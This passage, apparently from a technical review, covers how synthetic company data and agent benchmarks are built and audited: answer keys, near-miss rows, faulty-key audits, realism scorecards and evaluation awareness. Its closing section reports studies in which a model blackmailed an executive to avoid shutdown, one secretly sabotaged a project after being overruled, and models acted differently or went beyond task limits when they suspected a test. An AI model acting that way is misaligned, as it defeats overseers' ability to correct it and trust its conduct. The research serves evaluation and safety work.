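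The agent's plan for the first week deals with both. In it, the agent lists the 18% and 16.3% figures as a point to raise with Castellano, and tells Tran to correct three expense ratios in the wrong unit and add a missing date. However, the agent may not have found these errors itself. According to the paper, it wrote the plan at the start of the week, and the plan includes asking Castellano for the statements on Monday. Unless the agent revised the plan later, it knew the figures before it had the file. The agent receives descriptions of the people it works with, and these may have included the notes about their flaws. A list of planned flaws is part of the answer key, so the builder has to keep it away from the agent.

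Tran's errors are also harder to record than Castellano's. The instructions specify the type of error, but a model chooses the cells, so nobody knows which figures are wrong until Tran sends the file. It would be safer for code to insert the errors and log each one.

### Building a database around its questions

The second generator that Gruenbaum and colleagues describe starts from a list of business questions, such as which customers have unpaid invoices more than 30 days old. A language model designs tables for answering them and links each question to the tables, filters and calculations required. Code then fills the tables, making a set number of rows satisfy all of each question's conditions so that no answer is empty by chance.

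If a question has at least two conditions on the same table, the code also adds near misses, which are rows that satisfy every condition except one. One of the paper's examples asks about failed jobs in Europe that nobody has deleted. Suppose the table has four such jobs. It also has three near misses that succeeded, two that ran in another region and one that somebody deleted. An agent that ignores any condition now gets a different number:

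| Condition the agent ignores | Jobs it counts |
|---|---|
| none | 4 |
| the job failed | 7 |
| the job ran in Europe | 6 |
| nobody has deleted it | 5 |

Without the near misses, every agent in the table would count four jobs, and the tester could not tell which ones had read the whole question.

Code then tests the near misses by answering each question again with one condition removed, with a link between tables left out, or with no filters at all. Gruenbaum and colleagues call these shortcuts "lazy solvers" in their companion paper on the benchmark. If a lazy solver gets the right answer, the builder has to add rows or replace the question.

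Once the tables are finished, code runs every question on them and stores the results as the answer key. The key therefore includes any rows that match by coincidence, which a list of only the planted rows would miss. The generator can also move a database forward by a day. By default, this adds 5% more rows, updates another 5% and deletes 2%, and the generator then recalculates every answer.

A correct calculation can still produce an unfair key, so code also looks for these problems:

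- **Ties.** If Harrow's third- and fourth-largest customers each bought 90 pumps, a question about the top three has two right answers.
- **Missing tolerances.** An average needs a margin for rounding, or an agent can lose marks over the last decimal place.
- **Questions that contain their own answer.** An agent can copy the answer without opening the database.
- **Questions that share an answer.** Two different questions with the same non-trivial answer may not be testing different things.

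If a question about the simulated business products has a tied answer for one company, the team drops it for that company and keeps it for companies where the data gives a single winner.

None of these checks tests whether the stored query means the same as the question. If the model turns "contracts that expire in the next 90 days" into a filter that also includes expired contracts, the planted rows, the near misses and the answer would all be based on the wrong filter, and every check would pass.

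Gruenbaum and colleagues report that nine models each tried a benchmark question about the median time to resolve a support ticket three times, and none got it right. They attribute the pattern of failures to the difficulty of combining many records. That may be the whole explanation, but a faulty answer key would also produce 27 failures in 27 attempts, so the key is worth checking by hand. For example, a resolution time can include or exclude weekends, and a reopened ticket has two possible end dates.

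### Questions with no answer

Agents sometimes invent an answer when the data doesn't contain one, so a test should include questions whose answers aren't in the files. When the model designing a database proposes such a question, it has to name the table or column needed to answer it. Code accepts the question only if the finished design lacks that table or column.

The benchmark that uses the simulated products has two such questions among its 33. One asks for a Net Promoter Score, a measure of how likely customers are to recommend a company. No system in the test records this score, so the right response is to say that the data cannot answer the question.

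Such questions have to be a minority, or an agent could do well by refusing everything. Here that strategy would score only 6%. Across 891 attempts, the models wrongly declined an answerable question 99 times, almost as often as they gave a wrong answer (119 times). GPT-5.5 gave no wrong answers but declined 17 answerable questions in 99 attempts, while GPT-5.4 Mini gave 41 wrong answers. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately shows that GPT-5.5 lost marks through caution.

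A missing column is weaker evidence that information is absent when the company also has documents and call transcripts. If a customer says in a transcript that they would give the firm nine out of ten, an agent could reasonably report that as the customer's score. The builder therefore has to search the documents and transcripts too, even if an event log shows that nobody ran a survey.

### Checking answer programs against the event log

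In *SynthCorp*, the correct answer to each question is the result of a database query. Several models independently write a query for each question and check its parts against the log and the company's documents. If their answers differ, one agent defends the current query while others attack it by citing logged events. A judge then keeps the query, replaces it, or declares the question ambiguous. The debate ends when two rounds in a row agree, or after five rounds.

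A separate audit compares each query with the log. For the coffee shop that began recording milk choices on Day 3, it could catch mistakes like these:

| What the audit checks | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|
| The answer fits the history of changes to the data. | The query counts sales from before Day 3 as drinks with no milk. |
| The query reads only authoritative tables. | It uses the frozen copy of the old sales table. |
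| The filters match the rules that generated the data. | It counts free staff drinks as paid sales. |
| Adding rows to a frozen copy leaves the answer unchanged. | The answer changes, so the query must depend on the copy. |

SynthCorp discards any task that fails. It labels the rest by whether the log confirms the answer, only the event's notes agree with it, or neither does. Tasks in the last group stay in the benchmark as "unverified", so anyone using it should check the labels. For questions that combine several complications, the generator also removes one filter at a time and confirms that the answer changes, much as the lazy solvers do.

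The critics used the log to correct the answer to a question about the largest simulated company, a coffee chain. The question asks for a summary of the business as of 21 August 2026, including the number of customers in the Bronze loyalty tier. The first query used the current membership table and returned 880. But an event on 26 August had reassigned customers to new tiers and overwritten the old ones. The critics found this event in the log and rewrote the query to use a history table, which gave 826.

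Claude Opus 5.5 incorrectly answered 880 in all 12 attempts, even though the history table appeared in its search results twice. It got the rest of the summary right every time, so it would have had a perfect score under the original key.

This case weakens another argument in the paper. When graders ignore differences in format, the model's answers match the key in up to 94% of attempts, and *SynthCorp* treats this as confirmation that the keys are right. But the model's answers also matched the faulty key for the loyalty question. The models that write the key and the models that take the test can agree on a wrong answer if they tend to make the same mistakes. The log is better evidence because it records what happened to the membership table and when.

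The debate also exposed questions with two right answers. Prices at some of the chain's stores included 7.25% tax. An agent could remove the tax from each receipt, rounding each time, or remove it once from the total, and the results differed by $0.24 to $0.35. The panel fixed this by specifying in the question which method to use.

A question can also have one right answer but several reasonable formats. When Claude Opus 5.5 worked directly with the files, 56% of its failed attempts had the right numbers in a different form from the answer key, such as customers' names instead of their ID numbers. Every model failed the same three tasks, but 53 of the 54 failed attempts on them contained the correct answer. The builder can state the format in the question or write a grader that accepts several.

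An agent can also use a simple search instead of doing the intended work. Of the 78 questions that ask for a single number, 25 have their answer in one of the company's regular reports. Looking there is sensible, but those questions don't test whether the agent can write the query.

### Having an agent attempt the task

No query can produce the right answer when the task is to write a report or build a workbook, so the builder has to check a rubric instead. The pipeline that Zhu and colleagues built does this by having an agent attempt each task before accepting it:

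1. An agent does the work, with access only to the request, the files and its tools.
2. A model scores the result against each item in the rubric.
3. For every item that lost marks, a model blames the agent, the rubric, the task or some combination of these.
4. If the rubric or the task was at fault, the pipeline repairs the rubric, the request or the invented files. It makes no changes for failures that it blames only on the agent.
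5. The process repeats until no lost marks are the fault of the rubric or the task. If an item is still faulty after three rounds, the pipeline discards the whole task and starts again.

Attempting a task can expose problems that are hard to see by reading it, such as a request that relies on a measurement missing from the files. The rubrics average about 42 items. In the first round, the model attributed problems with 1.66 items per task to the rubric and 0.92 to the task itself. Together these make up about 6% of the items, or slightly less if some items had both faults.

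After three rounds, both numbers were zero. Zhu and colleagues present the decline as evidence that the loop works. But the pipeline accepts a task only when the model finds no more faults in it, so both numbers would reach zero even if the model missed most of the faults.

Comparing tasks from before and after the loop would be more informative. The team could have trained one model on each set, or asked people to look for faults in a sample of both. In their experiments, they varied only the amount of training data, from 5,000 to 20,000 tasks. The model they trained on all 20,000 improved on three tests of professional work, but it might have improved as much without the loop.

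The loop is also likely to miss some faults. One model, GLM-5.2, writes the tasks, attempts them and runs the checks. If it wrongly attributes a lost mark to an error by the agent, the faulty rubric item stays. The loop also never reviews items that earned full marks, so a wrong item survives if the model repeats the mistake in its own attempt.

### How far faulty keys move scores

Such errors also survive in existing benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audited two tests in which a system turns a question into a database query. As with SynthCorp, the right answer is whatever a stored query returns from the finished database, but people wrote the queries for these tests. The audit found errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from BIRD and 62.8% of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow.

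The most common problem, in about 58% of the faulty examples in each test, was that the query's author had misunderstood the data. In other cases the author lacked outside knowledge. One BIRD query, for example, counted kindergarten pupils in "grades 1 through 12". The totals include ambiguous questions, so not every error makes the stored answer wrong.

Earlier checks had not prevented this. Spider 2.0 had corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of validation and 5% in a second, so its answer key seemed nearly finished. A falling number of corrections, as in WorkGenesis, may only mean that the reviewers have fixed all the errors they can see.

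Jin and colleagues then took 100 random examples from BIRD, corrected the 48 that were faulty, and ran 16 systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. Rankings on the corrected examples correlated only weakly with rankings on the originals.

For six examples, the auditors also had to add rows to the database. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them without converting them puts a two-minute lap after an eleven-minute one. This mistake did not change the answer in the original data, so the auditors added a lap of just over eleven minutes to make the faulty query fail. Near misses in a generated database serve the same purpose.

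The largest effect comes from SciCode, a test of scientific programming. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined all 65 problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused correct work to fail. The most common type, with 77 cases, was an answer key that depended on a convention the problem never stated. An office test would have the same defect if it asked for Harrow's sales growth without specifying net sales. In another 33 cases the key was wrong, and in 13 the tolerance was too tight.

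Correcting the defects transformed the scores:

| Test | System | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode, whole problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| SciCode, whole problems | Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| BIRD, 100 examples | CHESS | 62% | 81% |
| BIRD, 100 examples | SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% |

Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth, although its score tripled. The gains are so large partly because a model must pass every step of a SciCode problem. On single steps, the twelve models' scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. An office rubric that requires every item has the same weakness, since one faulty item can fail the whole piece of work.

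Some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions that made the problems easier, and most of the scores come from one run per model. But a model can match an answer key that is wrong or assumes an unstated convention only by luck. Before the audit, the strongest models of 2026 had clustered near 60% on single steps, which looked like the limit of their ability. It took experts to find the cause, and Hu and colleagues judged that 78% of the defects that caused correct work to be marked wrong could be recognised only by someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics. A builder who generates accounting tasks probably needs an accountant to review at least a sample of the answer keys.

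Faulty keys can also mark wrong answers as right. Only eight of the SciCode defects were tests that were too lenient, but the problem was more common in BIRD, where the corrections changed an average of 16 results per system from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. In some of the results that changed to wrong, the system had made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. A review that looks only at lost marks, as the WorkGenesis loop does, would miss these errors, so the builder should also check a sample of the answers that passed.

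## Measuring realism when there is no real company to compare with

A task can have one right answer and still use files that no real company would have. If every order in Harrow's workbook were for ten pumps, net sales would still have grown by 8.1% and the answer key would still be correct. The builder therefore has to measure realism separately.

### The usual measure is distance from a real original

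Most work on synthetic data starts with a real table. A hospital might train a program to imitate its patient records, then give researchers the imitation. The hospital can compare the two by checking whether each column has the same mix of values, whether the same columns rise and fall together, and whether a model trained on the imitation works on real patients.

A stricter check is the classifier two-sample test, which mixes real and synthetic rows and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the test has found no difference. *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj, 2024) compared six methods, two of them commercial, for imitating databases with several linked tables. None produced a database indistinguishable from the original.

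The result depends heavily on the classifier. In *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, Zhang (2026) took real tables and drew each column's values independently of the others. This keeps the mix of values in every column but destroys the relationships between columns. If someone did this to Harrow's orders, a corner shop could buy 40 pumps while a large farm bought one.

A simple classifier that weighs each column separately could barely tell these scrambled tables from the real ones. The tables scored 0.978 to 0.998 on a scale where 1 means the classifier did no better than chance. Boosted trees, a type of classifier that can consider columns in combination, separated the scrambled tables from the real ones almost perfectly.

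An invented company has no real counterpart, so its builder can't run any of these comparisons. A real firm's records could serve as a substitute, but they are confidential. Builders instead use published statistics and known regularities in business data, search for machine-made patterns, run classifier tests that need no real rows, and ask people who do the work for their opinions.

### Eon's scorecard and detector

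Gruenbaum and colleagues use the first four of these for Era by Eon. Of the generator's 13 statistical targets, seven come from industry statistics and the firm's operational experience. Three describe only a general shape, such as a few customers raising most of the support tickets. The other three (where sales leads come from, and the mood and length of calls) are estimates.

A scorecard compares the finished company with these targets. It has 28 checks in five groups, called axes, each scored from 0 to 100:

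| Axis | What the checks measure | How Harrow's files could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fields | the mix or spread of values in one field | A third of all tickets are urgent, when the target is 8%. |
| Relationships between fields | whether related fields change together | Large customers place no bigger orders than small ones. |
| Time | working hours, weekends, and the spacing and order of events | Customers call as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. |
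| Distribution across customers | the share of deals, tickets and contacts that belongs to the busiest 10% | Every customer has exactly two contacts. |
| Text | variety of wording, and whether a ticket stays on one subject | A ticket's subject line is about a leak and its text is about an invoice. |

A check is unreliable when it has too little data. In one company with 12 customers, the same correlation was 0.55 with one seed and −0.26 with another. The scorecard therefore skips any check with too few records and reports how many checks it ran.

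The second instrument is a detector that searches the records for known signs of synthetic generation, such as numbered variants of a name, evenly spaced timestamps, and the same filler sentence repeated across hundreds of records. It calculates the share of records with at least one of these signs.

The scorecard and the detector catch different faults. Numbered names don't affect the scorecard's statistics, so a company full of them could get a high score. If most customers had two contacts and a few had three, the detector's rule about identical counts would not apply, but the scorecard would show that the contacts were spread too evenly.

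### Shuffled rows and q-error

Eon has two further tests for the databases that its second generator builds around a list of questions. In the first, a boosted-tree classifier is trained to distinguish the generated rows from a copy in which code has shuffled every column. Unlike in the earlier classifier test, success is the desired result, because it shows that the columns are related to one another. To allow for chance, Eon also measures how well the classifier separates one shuffled copy from another.

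If a classifier can tell generated rows from shuffled ones, the generated columns are related, but the relationships may not be realistic. Suppose a table has columns for price, quantity and total. In the generated rows the total always equals price times quantity, and in the shuffled rows it usually doesn't. The classifier could tell them apart from this alone, even if large customers in the generated data bought less than small ones.

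The second test uses q-error, a measure from database research. Before running a query, database software estimates how many rows will match so it can choose a fast method. A crude estimate assumes that values are spread evenly and columns are unrelated. The q-error is the larger of the estimate and the true count, divided by the smaller.

Suppose Harrow's table has 200 orders, five types of customer and four size bands, and someone asks for the large orders from farms. The crude estimate is

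200 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 10

If the table contains 40 such orders, the q-error is 40 ÷ 10 = 4. If it contains exactly 10, the q-error is 1. Real business data tends to produce large errors because it is uneven and its columns are related, while randomly filled tables produce errors close to 1.

A large q-error can have different causes. Farms might place 40 of the 200 orders, all of them large. Or they might place 160 orders, a quarter of them large, which is the same share as for other customers. Both cases give 40 large orders from farms and a q-error of 4, but customer type is related to order size only in the first.

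It is also unclear how large the error should be. Gruenbaum and colleagues borrow the idea from Hollywood, a synthetic film database whose builders showed that such estimates are about as inaccurate on it as on the real database. That comparison requires a real database, so for an invented company the test can only rule out tables that are flat and random. Gruenbaum's team describes both tests but publishes no results from either.

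### What the rise from 60.3 to 99.1 means

To measure its progress, the team generated 23 companies twice with the same seeds. The first version used the generator's old settings and the second used all the new realism features. The same scorecard graded both:

| Axis | Old | New | Companies with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fields | 63.6 | 97.7 | 5 |
| Relationships between fields | 54.9 | 97.1 | 5 old, 7 new |
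| Time | 83.2 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Distribution across customers | 36.6 | 93.9 | 4 |
| Text | 34.3 | 98.6 | 23 |
| Overall average | 60.3 | 99.1 | 23 |
| Lowest company | 41.1 | 94.9 | 23 |

The share of records that the detector flagged fell from 55.2% to zero. The detector had found 137 patterns in the old companies, including 40 where every customer had the same number of related records and 33 where timestamps were evenly spaced.

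These improvements are real, but the overall score of 99.1 mostly measures timestamps and wording. Only the time and text axes cover all 23 companies. At least seven of the new companies had no score on any other axis, or 16 if the other scores all came from the same few large companies. The new time and text scores average 99.15, almost the same as the overall score.

The generator and the scorecard also use the same targets, so a high score shows only that the generator meets them. It isn't independent evidence that real companies match those targets.

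Almost any attempt at realism would also have improved on the old settings, which gave customers fixed or evenly spread numbers of records, filled in each field independently of the others and reused a small stock of sentences. Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare Era with any other generator.

The developers used the scorecard and the detector to decide what to fix next, so they could have overfitted the generator to those checks. They therefore also score every change on a seed that they never used during development. The lowest-scoring company on that seed got 91, with no flagged records. This shows that the results don't depend on a lucky seed, but the developers can't use it to rule out faults that the checks don't cover, because they apply the same checks to both sets of seeds.

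In the transcripts, for example, the most common sentence in one very large company still appears 631 times after the revision, yet the detector meant to find repeated sentences flags nothing. This may be harmless, since people on real calls often say "can you hear me?" But the team doesn't publish how much repetition triggers a flag, so a reader can't tell how strict the detector is.

The team also hasn't calibrated the detector on a large body of real company records. Real records can look artificial too, because firms import thousands of contacts in the same second and give the second John Smith the username jsmith2. If the detector would flag 5% of a real company's records, a generated company with no flagged records would be suspiciously clean. A firm could avoid most of the confidentiality problem by running both instruments on its own systems and sharing only the scores.

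The companion paper on the benchmark gives different figures for what appear to be the same 23 companies. Its average score rises from 61.8 to 97.0 after five rounds of changes and later to 98.6, while the lowest score rises from 48.6 to 92.8. Gruenbaum and colleagues explain that they found faulty checks, corrected them and recalculated every score, including the original ones. One faulty check required a large vocabulary from a company with only three support tickets. The scorecard may have changed again between the two papers. The differences are small compared with the overall gain, but the checks that made up the "fixed yardstick" were not final until the end.

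### A simulated bank and a real one

Google's team could compare its simulated bank with a real one, which is rarely possible for an invented company. The simulated bank uses the same table layout as a Czech bank that released about a million transactions from 1993 to 1998. According to *SynthCorp*, the generator had no access to the real bank's rows.

| Measure | Real bank | Simulated bank |
|---|---|---|
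| Transactions at weekends | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Amounts that are round hundreds | 24.7% | 22.7% |
| Transactions per account in 30 days (median) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Transactions from the busiest fifth of accounts | 37% | 29% |
| 99th-percentile amount divided by the median | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| Account-days on which balances reconcile | 100% | 92.3% |

The simulated bank has thinner tails, meaning fewer extreme values. Its busiest customers are less dominant, and its largest payments are smaller relative to a typical payment.

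The close match on weekends is weak evidence of realism, because a generator that ignored the day of the week would also put about two-sevenths (28.6%) of transactions on weekends. That share is right for the real bank, which recorded transactions evenly through the week. It would be too high for Olist, a Brazilian online marketplace where shoppers place only 75% as many orders on a weekend day as on a weekday. In SynthCorp's simulated music store, the figure is 111%.

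The types of transaction differ much more. The team measured this with total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two banks' shares in every category and halves the result. If Harrow received 60% of its orders by phone and 40% by email, and a rival received 30% and 70%, the distance would be (0.3 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.3. For the three codes that describe a transaction, the distances were 0.44, 0.45 and 0.37. Matching the real mix would mean recoding roughly 40% of the simulated transactions.

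Most of that gap is acceptable, because the model wrote a rulebook for a bank in 2026, where card payments are routine, whereas card withdrawals were rare at the Czech bank in the 1990s. A modern bank that matched the old mix of transactions would be less realistic. The balances that fail to reconcile, however, would be wrong at any bank.

A test based on Benford's law gives an even more misleading result. In many sets of financial figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, and auditors treat large departures from this pattern as a possible sign of invented numbers. The usual limit for the average departure is 0.015. The average was 0.024 for the real bank and 0.012 for the simulated one, so the test would have flagged the real bank and passed the simulated one.

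Google's team also checked all seven of its simulated companies for regularities that researchers expect in business data, such as fewer sales at weekends and a small group of customers who do most of the buying. These two tended to appear only when the description of the business asked for them. Other oddities would be obvious to anyone who opened the tables:

- At the largest coffee chain, 82–100% of each day's receipts from Day 8 onward have a timestamp of 06:00.
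- At the insurer, 43% of policies have one of two premiums, $900 or $1,450.
- At the music store, 260 of the 558 track titles and 23 of the 40 artists also appear in a real catalogue that comes with the same public sample database.

The track titles look realistic because many of them are real. This weakens the test, since an agent may already know facts about their artists that the invented files contradict.

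### Do the values matter?

*SynthCorp* argues that realistic values are "much less important" for its purposes. Its tasks test whether an agent can find the right table, interpret a business term and write a query. For these tasks, the data only needs linked records that match and columns that fit their descriptions. If a question depends on a statistical relationship, such as whether discounts bring in more customers at weekends, the builder can add that relationship to the simulation. *SynthCorp* concedes that this argument would not hold if the simulation had to support decisions such as how to run a marketing campaign.

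This argument is mostly persuasive, but the values in the documents also determine whether a mistake changes the answer. If nearly every receipt is stamped 06:00, an agent that forgets to filter for morning sales will get almost the same total as one that remembers. The builder can fix this for a particular question by adding near misses, as Eon does, but must first notice that the times are wrong.

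The form of the documents seems a more serious problem for tasks like these. 93% of SynthCorp's documents contain fragments of SQL, the language for querying databases, such as ready-made filter conditions. The text also names the exact table, column or code for 91% of the facts that a task requires. A data team's guide might be written like that, but a café manager's memo would say only that free staff drinks don't count as sales, and the analyst would have to discover that the till records them as $0. An agent that finds SynthCorp's version can copy the condition straight into its query. None of the statistical checks covers this, although it means that agents need less of the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

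### Asking people who do the work

An experienced employee might notice a memo like that at once. The software company Salesforce asked professionals to judge the data for its benchmark *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), which has generated records for two invented companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. For each company, Salesforce recruited ten people, mostly in sales, who used its software several times a day.

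In each one-hour session, participants spent five minutes looking around the system, 45 minutes attempting up to five benchmark tasks, and ten minutes rating how realistic the records were and explaining why. For the company selling to businesses, 66.7% of the ratings were "realistic" or "very realistic", compared with 62.3% for the company selling to consumers.

Huang and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of experts, but 62.3% of ten people is not a whole number. The figures probably combine each person's ratings of several types of record, such as accounts and sales opportunities. If so, they rest on fewer independent opinions than the number of ratings suggests.

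The study also did not ask participants to rate a real company's records alongside the synthetic ones without knowing which were which. Real records might not have scored 100% either, since professionals often find other firms' data strange. Participants rated how well the records matched typical ones in Salesforce. The synthetic records' fields come from Salesforce's real designs, so a participant could reasonably give a high rating to records with familiar fields but implausible contents.

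The study rightly had people work with the data before rating it, because problems often appear only when someone tries to use a record. But the two companies have 29,101 and 54,569 records, and a person sees very few of them in an hour. That person can notice that a memo sounds wrong or that a ticket changes subject halfway through, but is unlikely to notice that a sentence recurs 631 times or that the busiest customers have too little activity. The ratings of Chimera's activity logs had the same limitation.

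A blind test would be more informative. The builder could show experts pairs of memos or tickets, one real and one generated, and count how often they pick out the real one. Even a few hundred documents from a firm that has closed would be enough.

### The same names and phrases

Repetition across files is especially hard for a person to see, and language models repeat themselves often. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models to write a story, 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories and a lighthouse in 51.2%. "Elias" was about 900 times more frequent than in recent English novels.

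The stories also repeated plot elements. Nearly half combined a name, a profession and a place from a list of 61 common words, and 56% of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

These favourites are hard to predict from the training data. OLMo 3's training data is public, and Hamilton and Mimno found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 words. A builder therefore has to generate a sample and count what recurs.

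*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured how often character names repeat in 44,782 stories from 20 models. Its main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a first name. This is the sum of *c*(*c* − 1) ÷ *N*(*N* − 1) over all names, where *c* is the number of characters with a given name and *N* is the total number of characters. The average was 7.3%. If office files were similar, a builder who asked a model to name the finance directors of 100 invented companies would find the same first name in about 361 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

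Banning the names that models overuse works badly. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models overused other names instead, and the share of names that appear in official registers of real people fell by more than half. Forbidding "Acme" would probably have the same effect, with another company name taking its place. A detector that searches for a fixed list of marks has a similar weakness, since removing those marks may produce others.

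Keeping track of the names already used worked much better. In this method, the model writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then proposes five sets of names and estimates how well each set fits. Code chooses among the sets, favouring names that have rarely been used so far. The chance of a match fell to 0.4%, and the names stayed nearly as natural as before.

Office files allow a simpler solution, because a finance director's name doesn't have to suit a plot. Before a model writes any text, code can draw names from a public register in proportion to how common they are. The company will then have several Davids, as a real one would. The aim is a realistic amount of repetition, because a workforce with no shared first names would also look odd.

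Phrasing is harder to control, and researchers disagree about how to measure its variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the paper used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same request look alike. Much of the effect disappeared under a fairer comparison, though some remained. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, whereas the earlier paper had concluded that the solution has to come from training.

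*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models' answers with people's answers to the same prompts, which largely answers the objection about comparisons. Across 23 models and 13 languages, the models' answers were more alike than the people's. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Using several models to write a company's files should therefore add some variety, but the models would still share some habits.

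None of these studies looked at memos, tickets or slide decks. Office writing is naturally repetitive, and a real company's weekly reports may well share a layout and half their sentences. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too. To find out whether Harrow's memos are too alike, the builder should compare them with memos written by several people from the same brief. Almost any set would look repetitive when compared with memos about unrelated subjects.

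## Whether agents can tell that the files are invented

An agent that reads Harrow's repetitive memos may realise that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness often matters little in a test of ability, because the correct growth figure is 8.1% whether or not the pump sales are real. However, it can make the results of a conduct test misleading.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study from Anthropic, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of an invented company's email. In one scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the scenario was a test.

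That gap does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because something else in a run could have caused both. Experiments that change the belief are better evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports a simpler experiment, in which models distorted information less and took fewer risky paths when researchers told them they were being evaluated, but underperformed slightly more. Stating in Harrow's instructions that the agent is being evaluated could therefore make it look better behaved and a little less able.

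A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more reckless. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which recreates a security incident, describes a run in which the model GLM 5.2 decided it was in an artificial capability test, which encouraged it to try solutions outside the limits of its task. But the paper does not treat awareness as the main cause of the misbehaviour it found.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave agents the chat history and files of an invented research project whose leader had overruled the agent's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it had voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, so it is hard to tell whether suspicion affected the agent's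 behavior.

### Four ways to measure awareness

The most direct method is to search the model's reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this while checking whether models would sabotage safety research. The team built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model plays the user and makes up the files and tool responses that another model sees. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the team could not read its reasoning.

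These counts include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. The counts also depend on what the tester considers a remark about a test. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of simulated workplace agents, excludes words such as "scenario" when they refer to something inside the story. By that rule, a Harrow agent does not count as having noticed the test if it writes "in the 5% discount scenario, growth is 7.0%" or suspects its manager of testing it.

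A tester can also show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), which introduced the term evaluation awareness, used this method and found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones substantially better than chance. But when Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate real coding sessions in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), it confidently labelled some of them as tests.

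Kissane and colleagues therefore prefer to show a judge two transcripts, one real and one from a test, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. A rate of 50% means the judge cannot tell them apart. The result depends on which real transcripts the tester uses. A judge may also favour a transcript because of its position in the pair, so the tester has to vary the order.

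The remaining method uses the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) started with 16 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one implied a real user and the other an evaluator. From the average difference in activity they built a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activity to score how test-like a new prompt is. They tested how well it distinguished real chat messages from honesty-test questions in six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

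Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers did contain one. A model can evidently represent the difference between real messages and test questions without mentioning it. The two also differed in topic, style and length, so the probe may have detected some of those differences instead, although the matched pairs make this less likely. To help researchers study unspoken awareness, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that prints a meaningless marker whenever it believes it is being tested, but never says so in words.

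Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied several measures to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model classified each transcript and searched its reasoning:

| Where the transcript came from | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
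| Real conversations with a newly generated last reply | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% |

The last column counts only remarks about alignment tests, so the zero for SWE-Bench is not surprising. GPT-5.2 recognised all the tests for cheating when asked, but mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. In the other runs, it may have noticed without saying so, or not thought about it until asked. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound and recognition when asked as close to an upper bound.

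Developers now report these measures when they release models. OpenAI accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic system card, note that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model voiced suspicion so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### What gives a test away

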